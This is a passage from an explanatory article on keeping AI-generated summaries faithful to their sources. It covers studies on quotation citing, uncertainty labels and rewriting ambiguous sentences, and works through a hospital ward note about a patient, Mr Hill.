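| Ordinary model that cites whole passages | 68% | 31 seconds |
| Model that selects short passages first | 82% | 14 seconds |
| Guan's system | 89% | 9 seconds |

These are useful gains, but Guan's system costs about eight times as much to run as a single request and adds 65 seconds per summary. Guan estimates that the time is worth it if someone checks at least three claims, and recommends the method for legal or medical review but not for summaries that people only skim.

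A system can still cite a genuine quotation for a claim that the quotation doesn't support. For example, it might link "Mr Hill stormed out" to "He left the ward at 9:20". A nurse could compare "stormed" with "left" in a few seconds. A motive based on several quotations would be harder for her to check, because each quotation could be accurate while the connection between them was invented.

Someone may also want to keep an inference and mark it as one. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether such marks survive when a model later condenses the notes. Each of 60 made-up claims appeared in two forms. One had its source and certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other had them in labelled fields such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". In one condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to reduce eight notes to 25 words:

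| What happened to the claim | Brackets | Labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with its uncertainty | 21% | 44% |
| Kept as a plain fact | 28% | 11% |
| Dropped | 52% | 45% |

Labelled fields preserved the uncertainty about 15 percentage points more often than brackets on both Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over two tight word limits. Full sentences that stated the source and certainty worked about as well as labels, but adding words to the brackets did not help. This matters for records that are summarised repeatedly. If a GP writes "Stopped ramipril (possibly because he felt well)", a hospital summary could easily drop the "possibly". The uncertainty would probably be more likely to survive if the GP wrote "Reason: not stated. GP's guess: he felt well".

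The labels worked badly when sources disagreed, because two conflicting accounts had to share one field. Separate entries for each speaker might avoid this, but Kwon did not test them. Guan's system, which looks for contradictions between articles, reported both sides in 61% of conflicts, compared with 18% for the ordinary model. Neither study shows that labels or quotations stop a model from making a bad inference.

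### Rewriting what the source leaves open

*Is the Top Still Spinning?* (Subbiah, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for correcting summaries that settle questions a story leaves open. Its example is the film *Inception*, which ends before the audience can see whether a spinning top falls, which would show that the hero is awake. A summary that says the top is about to fall settles that question. In the method, a model compares each sentence of a summary with the story, rewrites it if it is ambiguous or unfaithful, and explains the change. Otherwise, it leaves the sentence unchanged.

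One test of the method used the 568 sentences of the *STORYSUMM* summaries. In one story, strange figures take someone away, and the summary calls them aliens. Many readers find that reasonable, while others object that the story never identifies the figures. The rewrite restores the vaguer description, so both groups can accept it.

Three annotators judged whether sentences in summaries were faithful, seeing either the original sentence or Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rewrite. All three agreed in their judgments of 36% of the originals and 57% of the rewrites. At least two judged 20% of the originals and 89% of the rewrites to be faithful. When they saw both versions, they preferred the rewrite 77% of the time, so the more careful wording doesn't seem to have made the summaries worse for them.

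The figures describe only sentences that the model selected for rewriting. Its balanced accuracy at identifying the sentences that the researchers considered open to interpretation was only 69%. The annotators still disagreed about more than two in five of the rewritten sentences. Summaries written by people have the same problem. All three annotators agreed on 76% of sentences in human-written summaries and 73% in those by models, a difference that could be due to chance.

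Subbiah and colleagues sorted the ambiguities into four types: loose wording, assumed details, skipped causal steps, and implications stated as facts. "Stormed out" would be loose wording, and "frustrated" could be an implication stated as fact, if the note implies it at all. In one of the prompts they used to create test sentences, they tell the model to restore the details missing from skipped causal steps. This makes sense for a story that contains those details, but the ward note gives no reason for anything, so the same instruction might lead a model to invent one.

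The wording of a revision request also affects how strongly a model states claims. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test of a request to make invented research paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The paragraphs were already accurate and suitably cautious, but all 45 revisions strengthened the claims, for example by adding superlatives or removing words like "may". Instructions that tied the revision to the evidence reduced the problem but did not end it. A hospital that corrects a summary and then asks a model to make it read better could therefore undo the correction.

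### Mr Hill's summary, corrected

A faithful summary of the ward note could read:

> Mr Hill asked for pain tablets at 9:00. A nurse spoke to him. He left the ward at 9:20. His bag was later missing. The record does not show whether he received the tablets, why he left, or what happened to the bag.

The last sentence needs the same careful wording as the others, since "when he received the tablets" would presuppose that he got them, and "who took the bag" that there was a theft. Stating that the reason is unknown may also discourage readers from concluding, from the sequence of events alone, that the nurse's words drove him away.

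The note contains no stated reason, so the summary has none to attribute. If it did, the wording would depend on who gave the reason:

| The note also contains | A faithful summary | An overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Hill's words "I've waited long enough" | He told the nurse that he had waited long enough, and left at 9:20. | He left because of the delay. |
| the nurse's comment "seemed frustrated" | The nurse thought he seemed frustrated. | He was frustrated. |
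| his wife's complaint about a long wait, and the nurse's statement that she had sent him home | His wife said he had waited too long. The nurse said she had sent him home. | He left after a long wait. |

### Length and lost judgement

The corrected summary has 40 words, compared with 15 in the original and 24 in the note itself. A record that listed every unknown would be unreadable, since the note also omits what Mr Hill was wearing and whether it was raining. The summary only needs to mention a gap if the answer could change what someone does next. A nurse deciding on his next dose has to know that nobody recorded whether he received the tablets. For a reader without that decision to make, a shorter version would do:

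> Mr Hill asked for pain tablets at 9:00. A nurse spoke to him, and he left at 9:20, reason not recorded. His bag was later missing.

This is 26 words long, and it still mentions the nurse because leaving the nurse out would suggest that nobody had attended to him. In the summary of a long consultation, the extra words would make up a much smaller share. Standard phrases that appear in every record are easy to skip, and nobody has tested whether busy staff would keep reading such statements.

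The objection about judgement is more serious for a diagnosis than for a motive, because the next doctor needs to know what the last one thought. Attribution keeps that information and removes only judgements that nobody involved made. "Dr Shah suspects a peptic ulcer" is as useful as "Peptic ulcer disease", and it also shows whose opinion it is and that it isn't settled.

A model's guess can sometimes still be useful. If a patient mentions a new cough and a blood-pressure drug known to cause coughing, a reminder of the possible link may help the doctor. The software can show it to her as a question, outside the record, while the patient is still in the room. Likewise, it could prompt the nurse with "Did Mr Hill say why he left?" before she signs the note, when she is most likely to remember.
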